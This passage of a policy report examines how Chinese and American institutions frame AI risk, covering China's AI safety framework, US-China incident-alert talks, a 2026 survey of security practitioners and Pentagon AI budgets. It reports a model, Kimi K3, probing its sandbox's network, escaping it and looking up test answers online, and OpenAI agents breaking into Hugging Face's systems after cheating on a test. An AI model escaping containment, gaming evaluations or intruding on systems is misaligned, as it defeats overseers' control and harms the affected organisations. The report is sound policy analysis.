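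"Controllable" in this plan mostly refers to the state's control over a technology and its consequences, not to control over a machine that resists its operators. Translation obscures this distinction because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The name change that caused so much comment in Britain would be hard to express in Chinese. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* can cover a faulty robot, a stolen model, banned speech and a rogue system, and a translator has to choose one English word for all of them.

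### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese diplomats gave the country's most detailed official description of an uncontrollable weapon in a position paper for United Nations talks in April 2018. They listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it kills, it runs without human intervention for its entire task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. At about the same time, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons.

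The definition takes loss of control very seriously, but it is also very convenient for China. If a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, the ban wouldn't cover a weapon with a working off switch, and hardly any army wants a weapon it can't stop. China could therefore support the ban and still develop most of the autonomous weapons it might find useful.

Studies of writing from inside the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), find more practical worries. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), published by CNAS, describes Chinese strategists who expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, which some saw as an opportunity. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defense experts complaining about poor data, vulnerable networks,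 inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. Many of these are complaints an American test official could have made. In July 2025, three writers in the PLA's newspaper warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately, and argued that such machines must obey people.

These are published arguments, and some of the experts were presumably making a case for their own research funding, as their American counterparts do. Outsiders have much less evidence of what China does in practice. They learn about American practice largely from accident investigations, congressional audits, court cases and officials who talk to reporters, and China has few public equivalents. Contract notices show that the PLA buys a great deal of AI, and parades show some of the weapons, but neither shows how many tests a system passed or who can override it. The NSCAI assumed in 2021 that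 China would test its systems less than the United States does. That may be true, but published Chinese worries about testing don't prove it either way.

### Loss of control in Framework 2.0

China's plainest language on loss of control comes from its internet regulator. In September 2024, a technical body under the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the first version of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that a future AI might copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. No American presidential order has described this risk as directly. The second version was released on September 15, 2025, at the main forum of a national cybersecurity week, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

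The new version made preventing loss of control part of a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the new version as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of open-source models. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and not an official, went further in a commentary that the regulator published on its website. According to China Daily (2025), he wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and he included "the long-term survival of humanity" among the things to protect.

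Sheehan and Singer describe the framework, which is not a law, as a roadmap for standards, so it will affect companies mainly through the standards that regulators write later. It also belongs to a cybersecurity agency and doesn't set rules for the PLA. In China, as in Britain, bodies outside the military have been the most open in naming loss of control as a risk.

### Kimi K3 leaves its sandbox

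The framework had an early trial in August 2026, when the American company Frontier Security said that Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot's leading model, had escaped a cybersecurity test environment. The environment used software developed by Britain's institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar breaches.

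衡宇 (2026) gave a fuller account on a Chinese technology site in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, writing that K3 had probed its network settings, found a way onto the internet and looked up the answers on public sites such as GitHub. K3 did not attack anyone. The headline's joke that K3 had "lost control too" uses the same word for loss of control as the framework.

Frontier Security and the British institute each shifted blame away from themselves. Frontier Security's chief executive acknowledged a hole in the sandbox but said K3 lacked the safeguards that would have stopped other advanced models from using it. The institute called the company's claims about the institute's software "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users had to configure it properly. Frontier Security replied that it had used the default settings.

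No Chinese ministry or regulator appears to have commented publicly. Officials may have acted privately, and they could have had ordinary reasons not to comment on a small incident reported by a foreign company. Still, the regulator had published language that closely fit the case, and there is no public sign that it applied that language.

### Official talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and Biden and Xi agreed that November to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Official contact on AI risk then seems to have lapsed. In 2025 the two governments argued about tariffs and chips and announced no formal talks on the subject. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials defended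 the decision partly as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Even an official who cared only about beating China in AI could accept that argument.

Economic officials led the contacts that followed. On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip export controls were kept off the agenda. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the proposal covered incidents that threaten national security and that mistrust was the main obstacle. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of "consultations on economic and trade issues."

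Xi was in Washington later that week. On September 25, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A day later, both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But the Chinese announcement used "artificial intelligence" throughout (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

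Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), a news digest. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would extend the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to all military decisions, although "involved" is at least as weak as "in the loop."

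| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about serious incidents | Proposed the channel | Agreed to it within a week |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected to exchange best practices | Announced only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" |
| Human control | Bessent wanted human judgment "firmly in command" | Xi called for keeping AI under human control |
| International rules | Trump opposed global regulation | Xi urged coordination on safety |
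| AI chips | Tightened export limits just before the Shenzhen meeting | Still in dispute with Washington |

Bessent stated his expectations in a speech on November 10, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports the two presidents' positions on rules. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the chip dispute as unresolved.

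Both governments were most willing to discuss the measures that would restrict them least. An alert channel doesn't slow either side's research, whereas a limit on chips or training would. The channel's usefulness depends on details such as who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about either.

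The summer's incidents suggest that the threshold for an alert will be hard to set. K3 looked up some answers and harmed nobody, so a report about it would not be useful. OpenAI's agents spent days inside another company's systems, and a foreign government would want to hear about that early. But both incidents began with a model cheating on a test, and a government that waits to see how serious an incident is may send its alert too late. Alerting early also has a drawback, because a rival learns what the newest models can do.

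## What national security practitioners say: a 2026 survey

Strategies, speeches and summit statements record what governments are willing to say in public, but they are weaker evidence of what people who work in defense and intelligence believe. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit think tank, confidentially asked 111 national security practitioners more than 70 questions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026), published on September 2, reports the results. Respondents ranked misuse as the biggest threat, as officials do, but many also thought it quite likely that people would lose control of AI.

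### Who answered

IST started the project in October 2025 with money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the three groups that in 2020 had urged the National Security Commission on AI to take AGI seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) lists "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario" among the planned subjects. That same month, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, advised on the questions and supplied two of the report's four authors.

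IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 people took part, 16 in interviews and the rest online. Each could claim $150. Eighty-seven percent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47 percent (about 45 people) had served in the Pentagon, 21 percent (about 20) in intelligence agencies, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in White House offices, so the sample includes many diplomats and White House staff.

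The authors changed few answers. Respondents forecast when AGI would arrive by giving the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it. Two people gave the years in reverse order, and the authors corrected the order. Another 17 gave years in an impossible order, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035 but a 50 percent chance by 2032, and the authors kept only the middle forecast. Since 15 percent of the group made that kind of mistake, the group's other probabilities are probably rough too. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, called such numbers "a wild guess," according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

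### Misuse and loss of control

When asked to name the top three AI threats to national security, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second at 51 percent. Two threats tied for third at 39 percent: weak cybersecurity in AI systems, and people gradually ceding agency to AI, the passive route to loss of control.

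The military risk respondents ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. Weapons that kill without human authorization came second. The risk that an adversary's AI would erode American superiority, the main concern in the race frame, came third.

The median respondent expected AGI in 2032 and saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Some 87 percent of respondents put that chance at 10 percent or more. But answers clustered toward the two ends, with about a quarter of respondents saying 15 percent or less and another quarter saying 75 percent or more, so the median describes few of them well.

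Publicity from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) made the result sound firmer than it was. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), stated that 33 percent of respondents expected AI to escape control, but that figure was the respondents' median estimate of the probability. According to Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, although their median estimate was only about one chance in three.

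Respondents thought mass death much less likely. Only 40 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Suppose someone gives loss of control a 33 percent chance and catastrophe a 4 percent chance. Even if every catastrophe came from loss of control, that person must think it would lead to catastrophe no more than

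0.04 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.12

or 12 percent of the time. Either these respondents expect a loss of control to be survivable, or they had something fairly mild in mind.

The question's wording could have shown which kind of loss of control respondents had in mind, but IST did not print the questionnaire in its report. According to the press release, the question specified a severe outcome, with "no way to regain" control. Respondents may still have imagined different things, because definitions such as the one in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cover both active and passive loss of control. Someone who pictured an army unable to function without its software could give a high number without expecting a machine to rebel. The Council on Foreign Relations avoided this difficulty in its own 2026 survey by publishing the questions in *AI and the Next Global Order*.

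Respondents were also divided over whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. IST asked a smaller group of 42, mostly cybersecurity experts, whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None were highly confident, and 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how developers had built the system.

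### The 61 percent

IST gave the most prominence to its finding that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. The figure combines answers to two questions, one on how likely a catastrophe was and the other on how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. On the second question, 35 percent would accept a risk of less than 1 percent, 12 percent would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too unsure to say. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions.

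| Estimated risk, compared with the respondent's own limit | Share of the 56 | Approximate number of people | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 | 23% |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 | 8% |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 | 20% |
| No definite answer to one or both questions | n/a | 55 | 50% |

The nine people in the middle could be above or below their own limit, because they picked ranges instead of exact numbers. Without them, those above their limit outnumber those below it by only 25 to 22. Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, wrote in a foreword with IST's chief executive that "a majority of respondents" were at or over their limit. That is true of 34 of the 56, but those 34 are less than a third of the full sample.

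### Compared with official positions

| Subject | Respondents | Official position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed or safety | 29% favor speed, 32% favor safety, 38% want a balance | Hegseth's strategy treats moving too slowly as the greater risk |
| Nuclear weapons | 96% say only people should decide to use them | Broadly the same |
| Killing without human authorization | 56% would rule it out | Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review |
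| AI in mass surveillance | 52% would rule it out | The Pentagon wants AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" |
| Arms control for AI weapons | 61% in favor | Trump opposes global regulation but agreed to "minimum guardrails" with Xi |
| Loss of control | Median estimate of 33% within ten years | Emil Michael warned against a "doom loop" eight days after IST published |

Respondents agreed most widely on nuclear weapons. They also had doubts about AI in the systems that support a nuclear decision, where official rules are looser. Of the 42 who answered a separate section on the subject, half found adding AI to nuclear command and control concerning and 21 percent found it positive. They worried most about mistaken or ambiguous warnings, and about people trusting the machine when time is short. A Senate committee voted in July to bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon,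 but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the committee omitted a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

Small majorities of respondents supported the two limits Anthropic had refused to drop, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. IST asked which uses should be off-limits, not whether a supplier should be able to forbid them, so the result isn't quite an endorsement of Anthropic.

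On speed, the gap between respondents and officials is smaller than the foreword implies. Shanahan and his co-author describe the group as "tilted toward caution," but only about three more people favored safety than favored speed. Many respondents shared Hegseth's complaints about slow purchasing and fear of failure. One said, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They disagreed with him more clearly about testing. Hegseth had listed it among the blockers to eliminate, while respondents rated it the most effective protection against catastrophic risk. Several said the government could not check AI companies' claims for itself, which Cybersecurity Dive highlighted as a key finding. Only 10 percent would prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind the leading companies are building.

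### Who is missing

The sample leans toward people who already think about AI. About 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. An officer who considers the subject overblown is less likely to be in IST's network or to complete its 40-minute survey.

About 97 respondents, or 87 percent, put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or more. If all 239 people who were invited but did not take part would have put it lower, the share among all 350 invitees would be 28 percent. The true share is probably well above 28 percent, but how far above is unknown, and even the full invitation list was not a cross-section of the government.

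Self-selection has produced large differences elsewhere. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50 percent for the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent to a similar question in 2023. But people who know a subject may have good reason to worry more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Knowledge may cause concern, or concern may lead people to study the subject.

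IST also did not separate current officials from former ones. Former officials may have left before the latest models were released, or served under an administration that spoke more openly about loss of control. Some now work for organizations that study AI risk. If most of the concern came from former officials, the survey would be weak evidence of what current government staff believe.

### Before the July disclosure

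The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Respondents' worries about control therefore rested on argument and earlier evidence rather than on that incident or those that followed in August. This also means the survey cannot measure how the incidents changed opinion. IST's report discusses the incidents alongside the answers, so readers could easily miss that the answers came first.

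Tkeshelashvili said in the press release that she was sure the incidents "would have influenced the results." They probably would have, though not necessarily in one direction. Someone who had given loss of control a 20 percent chance might now say 50 percent. The same person might also decide that losing control can mean a week of unauthorized hacking, and rate catastrophe as less likely than before. IST would have to ask the same people the same questions again to find out.

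Earlier news may have affected the answers too. Responses began a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos and continued through the June export controls, so AI hacking was prominent throughout. That may have helped misuse rank first. IST also showed everyone the options in the same order, which could have helped too.

### Other surveys of experts

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts and also found little faith in institutions. Only 5 percent expected domestic bodies such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70 percent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

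Misuse also came first in another survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose their top three concerns from 24, and weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8 percent. That share is hard to compare with IST's 72 percent because a long list spreads out the votes, and random choice would give each option only 12.5 percent. The same experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as one. IST required 10 million deaths, and only 26 percent of its respondents put the chance of that at 10 percent or more, even by 2050.

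AI researchers may now want more restraint than security practitioners do. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The survey was in November, after the summer's incidents, so the difference could be due to timing as much as profession.

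### Why the answers differ from official positions

The sample is the simplest explanation for the gap, and given the 93 percent figure, it probably accounts for some of it. Researchers could test this by surveying randomly chosen staff at a few agencies. If the median estimate for loss of control fell from 33 percent to 5 percent, that would mean IST's result mostly reflected the views of its own network.

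Rank could also matter. Political appointees write strategies, and they may believe different things from their staff. Or they may privately share the concern but say nothing because speaking up would slow a program or contradict the president. If appointees now in office answered confidentially, low estimates would point to a real difference in belief, while estimates close to their staff's would suggest that incentives keep them quiet.

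Appointees might not trust a promise of confidentiality, but researchers can estimate how many hold a view without any individual revealing whether they hold it. They give half the group four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, that people will probably lose control of AI within ten years. If the first half agree with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, about 40 percent agree with the fifth. The method needs several hundred people to give a reliable answer, and there may not be enough appointees who work on AI.

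A split between current and former officials would be much easier, since IST already has the data and has invited outside researchers to analyze it.

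## Where the money went, fiscal years 2018 to 2027

If the way defense institutions frame AI's risks affects what they do, their budgets should change when the framing does. A dollar spent on one program can't go to another, so spending is better evidence of priorities than concern expressed in a survey. But the link between framing and spending is hard to check, because the Pentagon doesn't sort its spending by the risk it addresses, and the published figures often come from different stages of the budget process.

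The president requests an amount, and Congress then authorizes the programs and appropriates the money. The Pentagon obligates the money when it signs contracts, and pays the bills later. This ordinary yearly money is called "discretionary." In 2025 and 2026 the administration also sought "mandatory" money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Each fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year.

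### What can be documented

The best public source on recent research funding is the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the Pentagon's funding for fiscal 2025 and 2026 and its request for 2027 line by line.

| Item | Announced or requested | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's AI Next campaign | More than $2 billion over several years, announced in 2018 | Spread across DARPA's research lines |
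| Joint AI Center | n/a | About $90 million in 2019, over $200 million in 2020 |
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | n/a | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
| Contracts with four frontier laboratories, July 2025 | Ceilings of $200 million each | Only what the Pentagon orders |
| Pentagon AI office's main development line, plus Alpha-1 | $1.48 billion for 2027 | $379 million in 2025, $660 million in 2026 |
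| Autonomous systems of all kinds | $13.4 billion for 2026 | Spread across many lines |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion for 2027 | $226 million in 2026 |
| AI computing infrastructure | $46 billion for 2027 | None as of September 2026 |
| Test and evaluation technology, for all weapons | $3.83 billion for 2027 | $305 million in 2025, $1.67 billion in 2026 |
| Operational testing account | $112 million for 2027 | $349 million in 2025, $336 million in 2026 |

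The $2 billion for AI Next was not all new money, because DARPA said it covered both new and existing programs. One of the campaign's themes was making AI more robust. GARD, the program on deceptive inputs, was basic research, which DARPA funded mainly through its Defense Research Sciences budget line. In *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), DARPA requested $432 million for that line in fiscal 2020, including $221 million for mathematics and computer science. GARD was probably a small part of that. Intel led one of GARD's teams with Georgia Tech, and Intel (2020) described the work only as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

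The July 2025 contracts went to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to "accelerate" the Pentagon's adoption of advanced AI, as quoted in the law firm Mintz's *AI Implications In Senate And House Committees' Versions Of FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). Many headlines reported $800 million, the sum of the four contracts' ceilings, which are the most the Pentagon may order rather than what it has agreed to spend. That potential total was 80 times what Congress had allowed the AI Safety Institute for fiscal 2024. Anthropic is unlikely to reach its ceiling now that the Pentagon is excluding it.

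The Pentagon's operational testing office checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. Congress still provided nearly as much for fiscal 2026 as the office had received the year before. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested two-thirds less, though it may have moved some of the work to other accounts.

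### What Congress did with the 2027 request

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group buys and develops drones and other unmanned systems. The budget request would multiply the group's funding by about 242. DroneXL (2026) quotes Bloomberg as calling this the largest one-year increase "of any defense program or office."

But only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget. The Pentagon asked for the other 98 percent through reconciliation, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a bet. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the House's version of the NDAA, the Senate committee's version and the House appropriators' bill all matched the $1 billion, but none covered the rest. If Congress provides only the $1 billion, the group's budget will grow a little more than fourfold.

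The fiscal year began on October 1 without a defense appropriations act, and Senate appropriators were still drafting their bill in mid-November. They disliked how the administration had split its request. They wrote in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress in areas including drones depended on steady yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. They also noted that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. At that pace, if Congress approved the full $53.6 billion, the Pentagon would obligate less than $27 billion of it in the first year.

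Lawmakers also used the group's money as leverage. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would limit funds for the group and for the defense secretary's travel until the Pentagon delivered reports that earlier laws required. The bill would also write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with testing requirements and a central store of incident reports. The committee's summary gives no sum for this but lists an increase of more than $1 billion for unmanned vessels.

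### Estimates of the share spent on safety

The most careful public attempt to measure military AI research comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Jason Matheny founded after he left IARPA. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) examined the fiscal 2020 research budgets of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marines and DARPA. In these budgets, large "program elements" contain projects, and projects contain smaller pieces of work that the researchers called components. The researchers searched the descriptions for a list of AI terms, such as "neural network" and "computer vision", and a list of autonomy terms, such as "unmanned" and "swarm". Of 2,312 components, 287 matched the AI list and 789 matched the autonomy list.

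They then added up the money for fiscal 2018 to 2020 in three ways.

| What they counted | All AI research | Advanced AI research only | All autonomy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching components | $5.9 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Matching program elements, in full | $5.9 billion | $0.2 billion | $14.3 billion |
| Matching elements, plus matching projects and components found elsewhere | $11.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $23.4 billion |

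The largest estimate for advanced AI research, the work closest to field testing, is about ten times the smallest. Counting whole program elements includes work unrelated to AI, while counting only their components misses projects whose costs aren't broken down. The AI and autonomy totals can't be added together because more than two-thirds of the AI money was also counted as autonomy money.

Konaev and her colleagues did not estimate funding for safety because they thought any keyword search would either miss many relevant programs or include unrelated ones. Instead, they read the program descriptions. They found several programs on robustness and security, with DARPA in the lead, but judged that most descriptions didn't mention such qualities. Experts they consulted, including some at the Pentagon, largely agreed.

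They did count one word, "trust," which appeared in 18 of the 789 autonomy components and 11 of the 287 AI components, or about 2 and 4 percent. These percentages don't measure the share of research devoted to safety. An engineer can make a detector more reliable without writing "trust" in a budget description, and a program to make soldiers trust a machine might do nothing to make the machine more trustworthy. The word can also refer to something unrelated. The 2027 request includes $208 million for "Trusted & Assured Microelectronics," which pays for chips.

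The study also leaves out the later stages of development, when much of the testing takes place. It is good evidence that few program managers thought robustness worth mentioning to Congress when they wrote the descriptions in 2019, but weaker evidence that the rest weren't working on it.

### No line for loss of control

None of the Pentagon-wide research budget lines for 2027, from basic research through system development, has a title that mentions AGI, alignment or loss of control. These lines include all of DARPA's. The Army's lines from basic research through prototypes don't mention these topics either, and neither does the itemized list of $350 billion in mandatory spending in the Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

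The size of the budget lines can't fully explain this, since one of the Army's is for just $63,000. But DARPA groups many projects under broad titles such as "Advanced Complex Systems," for which it requested $540 million, and a project on controlling AI agents could easily fall under one of these titles. The White House asked DARPA in 2025 to lead research on interpretability and control, so such work may well exist. IARPA's projects are even harder to find, because the government publishes little more than the intelligence agencies' total budget.

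The Pentagon may be spending money on loss of control, but it has not asked Congress for any under that name. Congressional committees therefore have no specific request to increase, cut or question, and no official has to defend one. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, could publish the sum it had raised for alignment research.

### Why the totals mislead

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. The Pentagon requested $58.7 billion for classified research programs in 2027, up from $37.2 billion the year before and more than it requested for the drone group. Outsiders can't tell how much of that money is for AI, or how much of the AI work concerns safety.

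Even in the public part of the budget, the names of budget lines are an unreliable guide to AI spending. The Army had three research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their titles, totaling $68 million in fiscal 2026. It requested nothing for them in 2027. The Army probably moved the work to lines with other names rather than abandoning it, since the Pentagon called itself "AI-first" that year. The Pentagon also put $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence," whose details are classified, in a line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" that had received $3.3 million in 2026.

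The AI office's own budget has the same problem. Its main development line fell from $330 million in 2025 to a requested $11 million for 2027. Over the same period, Alpha-1, which helps pay for Hegseth's pace-setting projects, rose from $49 million to a requested $1.47 billion, so the main line alone is a poor guide to the office's development funding. DARPA also reorganized its budget in 2026 and dropped most of its old headings, including Defense Research Sciences, so its spending on reliable AI is very hard to compare before and after the change.

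Broad categories can exaggerate as well as hide. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion in mandatory money covered "all unmanned efforts," including training and maintenance, so part of the 242-fold increase comes from putting existing kinds of spending under one heading. The money is also for much more than autonomous machines:

- $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems
- $14.4 billion to defend against other people's drones
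- $13.5 billion for supplies, leased sites and containers
- $4.5 billion for the software that lets the systems work together
- $4.3 billion for personnel, exercises and training

DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than $70 billion, which also counted other drone and counter-drone weapons. Similarly, the Pentagon's mandatory request for AI computing infrastructure is $46 billion, but the Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal." The smaller figure covers one purchase within the larger program and leaves out $12.3 billion in operating costs and $4.2 billion in equipment for the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks.

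Spending on testing is especially hard to trace because program managers usually pay for it from the budget of the weapon they are testing. In the drone request, the $4.5 billion for software covers "parallel development and test activities" without giving a separate amount for each. If the software runs late, a manager can take money from the tests without Congress seeing any change in the total. The Pentagon can budget for testing separately, as it does in missile defense, where one $1.07 billion line is called "Ballistic Missile Defense Test."

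### Did the money follow the frames?

Three questions can help separate frames that shaped funding from frames that officials used to justify it: whether the money came after the frame, whether officials mentioned the danger when they asked for the money, and whether the funding changed when the frame did. A frame can't have caused funding that came before it. If the money kept coming after officials had stopped describing the danger that way, something else was sustaining it.

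#### Drones and the race

By 2021, officials mostly framed AI as a race. In 2023 the Biden administration announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems that could offset China's greater numbers, and gave it roughly $500 million a year. According to DroneXL, the program struggled to meet its targets, so in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command and renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group had $226 million for 2026, followed by a request for $54.6 billion.

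The funding came after the framing, but the framing doesn't explain well why funding rose and fell. Officials were at least as worried about China in 2025 as in 2023, yet the budget line was smaller. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which called military AI a race, came three months before the large budget request, but the Pentagon usually takes more than a year to plan a budget. The strategy and the request probably came from the same thinking, rather than one causing the other.

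Officials also justified the drones in the mandatory budget by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and the need for American factories. They invoked the race more openly for the extra $500 million for pace-setting projects, which they said would help the military "stay ahead of our adversaries." Stanley, then the head of the AI office, made both kinds of argument to Congress in May. He supported spending on computing centers by citing estimates that China had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI. His argument for drones was about cost and did not depend on China having an AI program. He called it "a losing equation" to fire a multimillion-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone.

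Defense and intelligence institutions still frame AI as a race, so we can't yet tell whether the funding would continue without that framing. Support for cheap drones continued through a change of president, a new name and Replicator's missed targets, probably more because of Ukraine's use of drones than any belief about who is winning in AI. The race framing may have had more influence on the $46 billion for computing infrastructure, where the battlefield evidence was less clear.

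#### GARD and reliability

GARD matches the framing more closely, because its managers asked for money to solve the problem they said they were worried about. JASON complained about the missing "ilities" in January 2017, and DARPA announced GARD two years later, describing attacks on machine learning as an "acute safety challenge." But researchers were publishing ways to fool neural networks throughout those years, and DARPA might have funded the work because of that evidence even without JASON's report.

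Research on unreliable AI seems to have continued after the Pentagon's leaders stopped emphasizing the danger. SABER, DARPA's successor to GARD, was still awarding work in February 2026, and DARPA's total budget grew from $4.4 billion in 2025 to a requested $5 billion for 2027. GARD was already winding down in March 2024, before the Trump administration put speed first, and DARPA programs normally last only a few years, so its end doesn't show that reliability had become a lower priority.

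Research of this kind was never very vulnerable to cuts, because a better library of attacks doesn't delay a weapon. The operational testing office was more vulnerable, since it can report to Congress that a weapon doesn't work. Hegseth cut its staff eight months before his AI strategy listed testing among the "blockers," so the strategy didn't cause the cut. He presented the cut as removing duplication and saving money, not as a judgment about AI. But in both the cut and the strategy, he treated independent checks as something that slowed the Pentagon down.

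The Pentagon asked for far less money for the office that judges test results, but money for testing as a whole did not fall. The budget line for test and evaluation technology grew more than twelvefold between 2025 and the 2027 request, though it covers all kinds of weapons, and hypersonic missiles may account for much of the increase. A wish to keep programs moving explains this combination better than a belief that the systems are reliable. If the Pentagon believed they were reliable, it would need less test equipment too. Program managers can use new equipment on their own schedule, but an independent office can publish findings they don't want.
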